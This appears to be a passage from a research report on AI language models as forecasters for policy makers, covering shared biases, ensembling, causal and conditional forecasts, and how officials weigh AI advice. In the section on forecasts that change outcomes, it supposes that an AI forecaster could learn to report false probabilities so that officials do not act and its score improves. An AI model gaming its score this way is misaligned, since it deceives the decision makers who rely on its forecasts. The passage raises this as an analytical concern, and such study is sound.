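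## Errors that lean one way and are shared between models

An official who distrusts one model's forecast can ask two or three others and average the answers. This works well only if the models make different mistakes, because averaging does not remove a bias they share.

### A lean towards "yes"

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models were GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old by late-2026 standards. For each forecast, Spiro calculated

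error = p − o

where p is the forecast and o is the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. These errors should average out to about zero. Instead, Claude's averaged +7 percentage points, GPT-4o's +12 and Gemini's +14, so all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". They saw no news articles, so one-sided coverage in search results cannot explain the lean.

Some of the answers were probably in the models' training text. On 27% of the questions, all three models gave the right answer a probability above 95%. Memorized answers have errors close to zero, so the errors probably leaned further in one direction on the questions the models had to forecast.

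A lean towards "yes" can be a lean towards 50%. Suppose 35 of 100 events happen, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them says 50% every time. The forecasts are 15 points too high on average, even though the forecaster has no preference for "yes". If 75 of the events had happened, the same forecasts would have been 25 points too low on average. Questions on forecasting sites resolve "no" more often than "yes", so forecasts that stay close to 50% look like a lean towards "yes" on those sites.

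Newer models lean the other way when "yes" is the usual answer, giving it too low a probability. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% of the trials were completed, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%.

Hedging cannot explain every case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometry. The estimates averaged 62%, with none below 50%, and the model solved 10% of the problems. People show a milder form of this optimism. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examined online prediction markets on whether people would achieve their own goals. When the price a week before the market closed implied a 50% chance, people succeeded 39% of the time, whereas events in other markets at the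 same price happened 48% of the time.

The direction also varies between models. On the questions about scientific advances described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three favoured "no". An official therefore cannot assume that a given model leans towards "yes". (Models can also lean towards one side of an economic argument, which matters mainly for forecasts of what a policy would do.)

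### Asking about success and failure

Measuring a lean against outcomes requires many resolved questions. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to do without outcomes by asking each question both ways. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, product launches and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes but is still unsure of some topics. A model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100, so the score is

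score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They tested 16 models from eight providers.

| Provider | Scores |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| Mistral | Large +12.2, Small +9.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
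| DeepSeek | V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Flash 3 +5.1, Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Opus 4.6 −5.1, Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

Fourteen of the 16 scores are positive. When a scenario stated the odds, such as a 25% admission rate, the models repeated them correctly and the score was zero. The questions were asked in six languages, and the scores differed nearly five times as much between models as between languages.

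Post-training seems to have a large effect on the score. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 open models before and after post-training. The score fell for all five Qwen models, from Alibaba, and rose for all four Llama models, from Meta. For example, Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, while Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2. The Llama result is less certain because the two largest Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training.

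Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they treat as about a third of its score of +10. That comparison is rough because the score adds two estimates together, so it would fall by 7.2 points if both estimates fell by 3.6.

### Whether the score measures optimism

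Swapping P(success) and P(failure) in the formula leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot show which outcome a model favours. A model that gives success a 90% chance and failure a 10% chance scores zero, however unrealistic the 90% is. A model that gives each outcome a 55% chance scores +10.

*OptimismBench* opens with the example of a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call that forecast optimistic, but its score is −15, which counts as pessimistic. The score also could not properly test the warning, because a model that followed it exactly would lower P(success) and raise P(failure). Equal changes would leave its score the same.

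Cho and Koshiyama publish the two halves of the score separately for six models, from a smaller set of runs. The last column of the table below rescales each model's two averages to add up to 100, to show how the model divides the chances between success and failure.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Score | Success, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
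| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51% |
| Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

On average, GPT-5.4, Haiku and Pro 3.1 each rated failure as more likely than success, even though their scores class them as optimistic. Haiku and Sonnet divide the chances almost identically, even though their scores have opposite signs. The name "optimism" is therefore not justified for these models. Because the scenarios are invented, nobody can say whether 47% or 51% is closer to the truth. The score does show that most of the models gave the two outcomes too much probability in total.

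The same thing happens when neither answer is good or bad. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a particular label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities added up to 105% on average when the model wrote them out, but only 74% when the researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes". So the sign of the score can depend on how researchers obtain the probability.

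So a general tendency to answer "yes" is also an incomplete explanation. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five older models on classifying passages from legal documents. In English, they accepted a label less often when asked a yes-or-no question about it than when choosing between two labels. Braun concludes that models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. But when asked whether they disagreed with the label, all five said "yes" more often than their choices between the two labels implied. A tendency to reject the suggested label fits these results better than a preference for the word "no".

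Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six of the seven models had negative scores on these questions, meaning that their two ratings added up to less than 100. GPT-5.4 scored −37 because its ratings added up to 63. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution about acting, but the scores could equally reflect reluctance to recommend anything strongly.

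Forecasts are still faulty if the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100%. If a model gives each a 55% chance, someone could treat the forecasts as prices, sell a one-dollar bet on each for 55 cents and make 10 cents whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure contradictions in 15 models' forecasts of share prices. The profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked. Models with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate, so asking a question both ways can help to identify a weak forecaster, but it cannot detect optimism.

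### How alike the models' errors are

Spiro's study also tested whether the three models made the same errors. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Removing the questions whose answers had probably leaked made almost no difference.

Three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones, by the formula given earlier for overlapping news reports. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3 and concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

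That conclusion is too strong, because every error subtracts the same outcome. When an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error, and when it does not, everyone who gave it more than 0% has a positive one. This makes errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Here are two forecasters who answer four questions:

| Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B | Error A | Error B |
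|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 60% | 60% | −40 | −40 |
| Did not happen | 60% | 40% | +60 | +40 |
| Happened | 40% | 40% | −60 | −60 |
| Did not happen | 40% | 60% | +40 | +60 |

The errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though the forecasts are uncorrelated. Even two people who picked every forecast at random between 0% and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the events happened. Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence that the models arrive at their forecasts in similar ways.

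Subtracting one model's error from another's removes the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts:

(p₁ − o) − (p₂ − o) = p₁ − p₂

From Spiro's published figures, the typical size of this difference (its root mean square) works out to about 25 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude and 29 points for each of the other pairs. These disagreements are large if the models are treated as a single oracle.

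They also determine how much averaging would help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out the standard identity for the mean of several forecasts:

Brier score of the mean = average Brier score − disagreement

where disagreement is the average squared distance between each forecast and the mean forecast. The three models' Brier scores averaged 0.175, and their disagreement works out at 0.026. The mean of their forecasts would therefore score about 0.150, better than Claude, the best of the three, at 0.161. It would still be 11 points too high on average, because all three models lean towards "yes".

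Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 between models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's, but the figures for people come from earlier research on crowds, not from these questions. A fair test would calculate the same correlation for individual Metaculus forecasters who are about as accurate as the models, using the same 568 questions. If it were also about 0.75, the models' errors would be no more alike than those forecasters' errors. Simulated worlds offer another test, because the true probabilities are known.

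Multiple-choice tests give better evidence that models share mistakes, because two models can both be wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models will often agree by both being right. Some of the shared mistakes may be due to the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose them too. Comparing wrong answers also doesn't work for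 yes-or-no forecasts, which have only one wrong answer.

Forecasts are much more alike when they come from copies of the same model, as when a ministry asks one model to answer as a panel of different economists. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested this with forecasts of economic figures such as unemployment. The middle half of the simulated panel's answers usually fell within 0.001 percentage points of each other, compared with 0.17 points or more for a panel of human forecasters. The simulated panel was often about as accurate as the human one, but its agreement can't be used to judge how certain the forecast is.

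Shared errors also limit older kinds of forecasting. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that research teams used to predict Covid-19 cases in the United States. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining models with independent and unbiased errors would have improved it by 97%. Some of that gap was unavoidable, since a new variant could surprise every team at once.

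### Whether human forecasters absorbed the lean

If forecasters consult language models, the models' errors could spread to human forecasts. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023, and tested whether the crowd had moved towards the forecasts the three models later gave.

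The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it had also moved towards the correct answers, which those forecasts partly matched. After allowing for this, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between them. The 95% interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them, so the result is consistent with no influence.

This null result is weak. The test had 23% power, so if the true effect were as large as the estimate, a study of this size would miss it about three times in four. By the standard calculation, reaching the usual 80% power would take roughly 1,300 questions, more than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests would be enough. The timing is a bigger problem, because few people could have come to rely on ChatGPT within three months of its launch, and none of the three models in the study existed yet. The result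 therefore shows little about forecasters who use AI every day in 2026.

Spiro also compared the models' lean with the crowd's on five topics. Before ChatGPT's launch, the two were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for example, the models and the crowd were both 25 points too high. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but with only five topics, a change that large could easily be due to chance.

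The shared outcomes could also produce this pattern. If few of the technology events in the sample happened, both the models and the crowd would look too optimistic about technology. Spiro used the same figures for the models' lean in both comparisons, and about three-quarters of the questions had resolved before the launch. So the models' figures probably shared most of their outcomes with the earlier crowd forecasts and few with the later ones, which alone would make the first correlation higher. The technology figure for the earlier period also comes from only 16 questions.

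### Mixing models and letting them confer

Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested which models are worth combining. They had five models forecast 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, then scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

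Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best possible team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which inflates its score. The result still suggests that adding a second model helps more when its forecasts often differ from the first model's, provided that it is about as accurate.

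Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, then forecast again after being given the group's forecasts and reasons. Error, measured by a logarithmic score, fell by about 4% when the group was made up of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and all three had started with the same information. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

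The p-value for the mixed group was 0.017, which would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance after adjusting for the study's four comparisons. Xu and colleagues add that the study did not measure whether the mixed models made different errors, so it does not establish why they improved.

Copies of one model can benefit from conferring if they start with different evidence. In Li, Tao and colleagues' *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 250 Polymarket questions. In the standard arrangement, each copy read every document and saw the others' probabilities and reasons. Disagreement between the copies fell by about three-quarters after one round, and the mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.182.

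The researchers then gave every copy the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The copies exchanged reasons and the documents they cited, but not probabilities. This improved the score to 0.165. Hiding the probabilities while letting every copy read everything also gave 0.165, so dividing the evidence added nothing on these questions. Dividing the evidence did help on a second set of 231 questions, where the score was 0.221 with divided evidence and 0.243 without. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit by having the models exchange reasons without probabilities.

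Conferring does not remove a lean that all the copies share. On the Polymarket questions, only 23% of which ended in "yes", the forecasts were still too high. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* therefore pulls the mean forecast towards 30%:

new p = 0.30 + w(p − 0.30)

where w is 0.5 for forecasts above 30% and 0.8 for those below. A forecast of 70% becomes 50%, while one of 10% becomes 14%. The researchers chose these numbers using the Polymarket questions, then applied them unchanged to the second set, where the Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.201.

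"No" was also the more common answer in that set, where 36% of questions resolved "yes". About 75% of the cancer trials were completed, and the same correction would cut a reasonable forecast of 70% for them to 50%. Before using the correction, a health ministry would need to know how often questions like its own resolve "yes".

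## Forecasting the effects of a policy

To decide whether to run a vaccination campaign, a health ministry needs to know how many measles cases to expect both with the campaign and without it. Many of a minister's questions require this kind of comparison. The answers are hard to score because the country will see only one of the two outcomes.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. A causal forecast estimates what an action would change, compared with not taking it. Alexander illustrates the difference with the 2026 US midterm elections. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win. The correct answer could be "probably" even if the Democrats' policies do no harm. Voters tend to punish the party in power for a bad economy, so a Democratic victory would suggest that the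 economy was already bad, and bad economies often stay bad for a while.

For example, suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad on election day. The opposition wins 70% of the time if it is bad and 30% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has an 80% chance of being bad a year later, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The conditional forecasts are then:

- If the opposition wins: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% chance of a bad economy
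- If the government wins: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% chance of a bad economy

Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who read the 24-point gap as the effect of electing the opposition would be wrong, because in this example who wins makes no difference.

A causal forecast compares the two winners from the same starting point, then averages over the possible starting points:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

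Here Y is a bad economy next year, z is the state of the economy on election day, and do(X) means making X happen instead of observing that it happened. For either winner, the probability of a bad economy next year is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, so the election result has no effect on it.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that an AI forecaster could do this with many starting conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but only moderately expensive for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method will miss any cause that nobody thought to list. Listing too much can also cause errors. For example, holding next year's tax rates fixed removes part of the election's effect.

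AI forecasters that learn only from records of past events tend to predict what usually accompanies a policy rather than what the policy would cause. If a city sends more police to districts where it expects crime to rise, its records will show more police alongside more crime. A system trained to predict those records may forecast that adding police would increase crime.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, found that four systems for forecasting series of numbers predicted from associations rather than from the effects of interventions. These systems are not language models. Users can enter planned future values for something they control, such as a price, and compare the forecasts. Bai simulated data in which raising the control by 1 raised the outcome by 1, while a hidden factor also moved both. Chronos-2's estimate of the effect was 0.77 higher on average when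 it learned from these data than when it learned from data in which the control varied independently of the hidden factor. Supplying the past and future values of the hidden factor should have removed this gap, but only reduced it to 0.40. For another system, TiRex-2, the gap did not fall at all. Further training on simulated interventions cut the gap by more than half and made ordinary forecasts only 1% to 3% less accurate.

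Language models are also trained on text about experiments and the difference between correlation and causation, so they may do better than these systems. Researchers have tested language models in the simulated worlds described earlier.

### Learning one new fact

*ForecastBench-Sim* tested conditional forecasts in the strategy game FreeCiv. Each of the 24 models first forecast an event, such as whether a civilisation would have more cities than its rival by a certain turn. The researchers then revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that the civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. The correct answer was how often the event happened in replays where that fact was also true.

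| Forecast | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True starting probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the base rate, which is a realistic standard. The last row is an ideal that no forecaster could reach from the report alone.

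When a fact changed the true probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much less accurate about the size of the change. Their forecasts moved by 17 points on average, while the true probability moved by 7. The size of the errors varied widely between types of question, so the models did not overreact every time.

The models' forecasts before they learned the new fact were about as far from the correct answer as their forecasts afterwards. The new fact made forecasts worse when it concerned the same quantity as the question, as when a model learned that a civilisation had lost cities and then had to forecast its number of cities. This may be because the models were already forecasting too little growth, and bad news lowered their forecasts further. On the other questions, the new fact made forecasts slightly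 better.

An official who asks a language model how likely a coup is if the army chief resigns should also ask how likely a coup is without assuming the resignation. If that probability is far from the base rate for similar countries, the conditional forecast probably is too. The direction of the change between the two forecasts is more trustworthy than its size.

### A simulated vaccination campaign

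An intervention is a better test of causal forecasting because the researchers decide what changes. *ForecastBench-Sim* used a disease simulator with regions of 5,000 people. The models read a report on the first 20 days of an epidemic, then forecast how many people would be infected by day 40 or day 60 if the region vaccinated 25%, 50% or 90% of its population on day 21. The vaccine cut the risk of infection from each exposure by 95%. In the region where the disease spread most slowly, the median results of 1,000 replays were:

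| Share vaccinated | New infections from day 21 to day 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,669 |
| 25% | 863 |
| 50% | 388 |
| 90% | 55 |

The basic calculation is short. On day 20, this region had 327 infectious people, and 4,569 of its 5,000 people had not yet caught the disease. Each person had about six contacts a day, with a 3% chance of passing on the infection at each. The expected number of new infections the next day is

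6 × 0.03 × 327 × 4,569 / 5,000 ≈ 54

About 33 people recover each day, fewer than are newly infected, so the epidemic is growing. Vaccinating a quarter of the population cuts new infections to about 41 a day, which is still more than the recoveries. Vaccinating half cuts new infections to about 28 a day, so the epidemic starts to shrink.

More capable models tended to make more accurate forecasts under vaccination, with a correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and a general index of capability. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, although such a forecast is easy to beat. The standard epidemic equations, which repeat the calculation above for each day, beat most of the models when there was no vaccination. The researchers did not compare the equations with the models in vaccinated regions.

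These scores also do not measure the effect of the vaccine directly. Suppose a model correctly forecasts 388 infections with half the population vaccinated, but forecasts 1,000 without a campaign, when the correct number is 1,669. The two forecasts would then imply that the campaign prevents 612 infections, when it actually prevents 1,281. A ministry comparing the campaign's benefit with its cost needs both forecasts to be right, or at least wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

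An earlier pilot of *ForecastBench-Sim* tested two interventions in FreeCiv: changing a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. Knowing about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models. To check that the models were not just reacting to the word "if", the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, and its Brier score stayed about the same (0.165, compared with 0.169). Claude responded to the real change of government but forecast its effects badly, with a score of 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50%.

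### Forecasting the results of real trials

The best results for language models come from real experiments. Economists often register a trial before running it, describing the intervention, the people taking part and the outcomes they will measure. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models these descriptions and asked them to forecast the effects. The final sample had 1,459 effects from 36 papers, whose results came out after the models' training cutoffs.

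Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, which allow comparison between outcomes as different as income and exam marks. The latest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 effects. On an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.8 points. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. The models' uncertainty ranges were also about right, unlike those for measles cases described earlier, and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict.

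Small errors are easier to achieve when most effects are small. Always predicting no effect gave a mean squared error of 0.040, and GPT-6 Astra roughly halved that to 0.021. The model's average error was nearly twice its median error because it missed some effects by much more than others. Vivalt did not compare the models with human experts on the same trials.

A minister's question is usually harder to answer than one about a registered trial. The details of a trial are already settled, and forecasts were more accurate when the description was longer. A trial also involves a limited group of people. Job training may help 500 people find work more easily, but 500,000 trainees will compete with one another for the same jobs. Only two of the 39 studies that Vivalt first selected were not randomised trials. These two examined school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with US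 food benefits, and they are too few to show how well models forecast the effects of such policies.

### Whether models favour government intervention

People who disagree about politics often disagree about what a policy will do. Supporters of free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of government intervention tend to expect employment not to fall. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 language models were more accurate when the evidence supported one side than when it supported the other.

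The researchers started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Four language models, which did not see the results, judged what each side would expect. The researchers classified a finding as contested when the models' majority verdicts for the two sides differed. Of the 1,056 contested findings, 878 had a published result that matched one side's expectation. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% and the other 98%.

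The 20 models then read a description of each study's setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, insignificant or mixed.

| Models | Correct when the result was pro-intervention | Correct when the result was pro-market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on pro-intervention results. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which did slightly better on pro-market results. The average gap was 20 points in healthcare and 1 point in trade.

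The gap may not be due to ideology, because 58% of the 878 published results were pro-intervention and 42% were pro-market. A hypothetical model with no political lean might reliably answer 30% of the questions and guess "pro-intervention" 58% of the time on the rest, matching the share of such results. It would get 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.58 = 71% of the pro-intervention results right and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.42 = 59% of the pro-market ones. The 20 models actually averaged 70% and 60%.

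Lee and colleagues checked whether pro-market results were simply harder to predict. When they matched findings of similar difficulty, the average gap only fell from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But the imaginary model would still show a gap in the matched sample, because it would keep guessing in the same proportions. A more direct check compares how often the models predicted each side's result with how often it occurred. On average, the models leaned toward intervention about as much as the published record did. Among predictions that agreed with either side, 59.5% were pro-intervention, less than 2 points above the actual share.

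That record could itself be skewed if journals prefer some results to others, and individual models may lean further than the average. Post-training may also contribute. It widened the gap from 11.5 to 16.4 points in one Qwen model and from 9.9 to 20.3 in another. The most recent models in the test had the smallest gaps, so a current model may not favour intervention. A ministry could check by testing the model on past policies with known results, half of them favouring each side, and seeing which ones it gets wrong.

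### Results that defy expectations

A forecaster with no political lean can still rely too much on what seems plausible. When some daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, probably because the fine made lateness feel like a service they could pay for. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), the independent researcher Yanjie He tested four models on this and 39 other published policy evaluations, using five prompts.

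On questions about whether an outcome rose, fell or did not change significantly, prompting the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points when the true result was obvious, but by only 13.8 points when it was counter-intuitive. With step-by-step reasoning, the models got 84% of the counter-intuitive cases right. Reasoning that starts from the assumption that fines discourage lateness can include several sensible steps and still reach the wrong answer.

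The evidence is limited because only eight of these questions had counter-intuitive results. Two of them account for many of the errors. The models were right 39% of the time on daycare fines and 38% on US laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, which the benchmark counts as having increased violent crime. The three people who checked what counted as counter-intuitive showed only fair agreement. Researchers still dispute the handgun result, and whether a person finds it surprising probably depends on their politics.

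The strongest model in the test, GPT-5.2, was right in 94.5% of the counter-intuitive cases, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4.1. Newer models may therefore get fewer of these cases wrong, at least for well-known studies that were probably in their training text. A new policy with a surprising effect would be a harder test.

Accuracy varied most between policies, but the prompt's wording also mattered a lot. Across all the questions, accuracy was 81% with a plain prompt. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician lowered this to 69%, mainly because it answered "no significant change" too often. Adding an invented consensus of analysts that the policy had no effect lowered it to 57%. An official who mentions the department's view when asking for a forecast risks getting a forecast that repeats it.

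### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it is about. A health agency's warning of a large outbreak is self-defeating if it leads the government to impose social distancing that prevents the outbreak, which makes the warning look wrong. A prediction that a bank will fail is self-fulfilling if it leads customers to withdraw their money and this causes the bank to fail.

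Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a forecast F as correct if it matches the probability that results from publishing it:

F = P(Y | do(F))

Sometimes no forecast meets this condition. Suppose distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain, and the government imposes it whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. If the agency publishes 80%, the government acts and the true chance becomes 0%. If the agency publishes 20%, the government does nothing and the true chance becomes 100%. Every number the agency could publish is wrong, however much it knows about the disease.

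A correct forecast can exist if the response is more gradual. If a forecast of F prompts precautions that bring the chance of an outbreak to 0.9 − 0.8F, then a forecast of 50% is correct, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. To find that number, the agency would have to predict how people will react to it. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one can be correct. A forecast of a 5% chance that a bank will fail might reassure customers and prove accurate, while a forecast of 95% might cause a panic and prove just as accurate. A forecaster who considers only accuracy then has no reason to prefer the harmless forecast.

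The agency can avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each action the government might take. In the first example, it would publish a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both numbers remain correct whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several future emissions scenarios.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If people also stay at home because of the forecast, the chance of an outbreak without official distancing still depends on what the agency publishes. The agency would then need forecasts for combinations of government action and public behaviour. The forecast must also account for any common causes of the action and the outcome. If governments impose distancing mainly when hospitals are already filling up, past data may link distancing with more illness.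 Treating that link as an effect of distancing is the same error as blaming the opposition for an economy that was bad before it won.

Separate forecasts for each action are harder to score, since only the forecast for the chosen action can be compared with an outcome. Scoring only that forecast can reward dishonesty. Suppose an outbreak is certain without distancing and has a 30% chance with it. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the government imposes distancing, and the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecaster instead says that an outbreak is certain either way, the government sees no point in distancing, the outbreak happens, and the forecaster gets a perfect score of 0. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out this kind of problem in general. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things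 turn out for the decision maker.

An AI forecaster trained on the outcomes of forecasts that officials acted on could learn the same habit without anyone intending it. Recalibration would cause a simpler problem. If officials act on every 70% warning and prevent half of the events that would otherwise have happened, only 35% of the predicted events will happen, and the system will look too pessimistic. A developer who corrected for this would lower the probabilities in future warnings, perhaps so far that officials no longer act. To avoid that, the developer would need to record what officials did after each forecast and compare the outcome with what the system had forecast for that action.

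## What people do with an AI forecast

A biased forecast does harm only if it changes what someone decides. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the government of country X will fall this year, then reads an AI forecast of 60%. The official could ignore the forecast, in which case its bias has no effect, or adopt the 60% figure with all of its bias. Most people move their own estimate part of the way toward the forecast.

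### How much weight advice gets

People's estimates tend to stay close to the first number they consider, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An official who reads the 60% before thinking about the question may start from that figure and adjust too little. One who has already settled on 20% may stay too close to that instead. Researchers therefore often ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and let them revise. They can then calculate the weight on advice:

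weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the official moves from 20% to 36% after seeing an AI forecast of 60%, the weight is (36 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The weight is also the share of any bias in the forecast that passes into the official's estimate. If the forecast was 20 points too high, the bias raised the estimate by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, from 28% to 36%. A ministry that draws up evacuation plans when the estimate is above 30% would then be doing so only because of the bias.

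Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured this weight in a game where 69 people on a university course played city managers. The players forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a city grant, then saw advice labelled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight was 0.38 for the city's AI system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the small differences may reflect the tasks rather than the labels.

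The ratio is erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who moves from 20% to 26% after reading a forecast of 22% has a weight of 3. Liu and Sinchaisri therefore left out gaps of less than five units and limited each weight to between 0 and 1. When they fitted one weight per source to all the rounds, which counts wide gaps more heavily, the weights rose to between 0.55 and 0.65. The players may have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own estimate, which is also when a badly wrong forecast does the most damage.

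When the players saw advice from both AI sources, they gave their own estimate a weight of 0.35, the city's system 0.37 and the personal assistant 0.28. If both AI forecasts were 10 points too high, a player with an unbiased first estimate would reach a final estimate 6.5 points too high. Consulting a second AI system can therefore increase the error if it shares the first one's bias.

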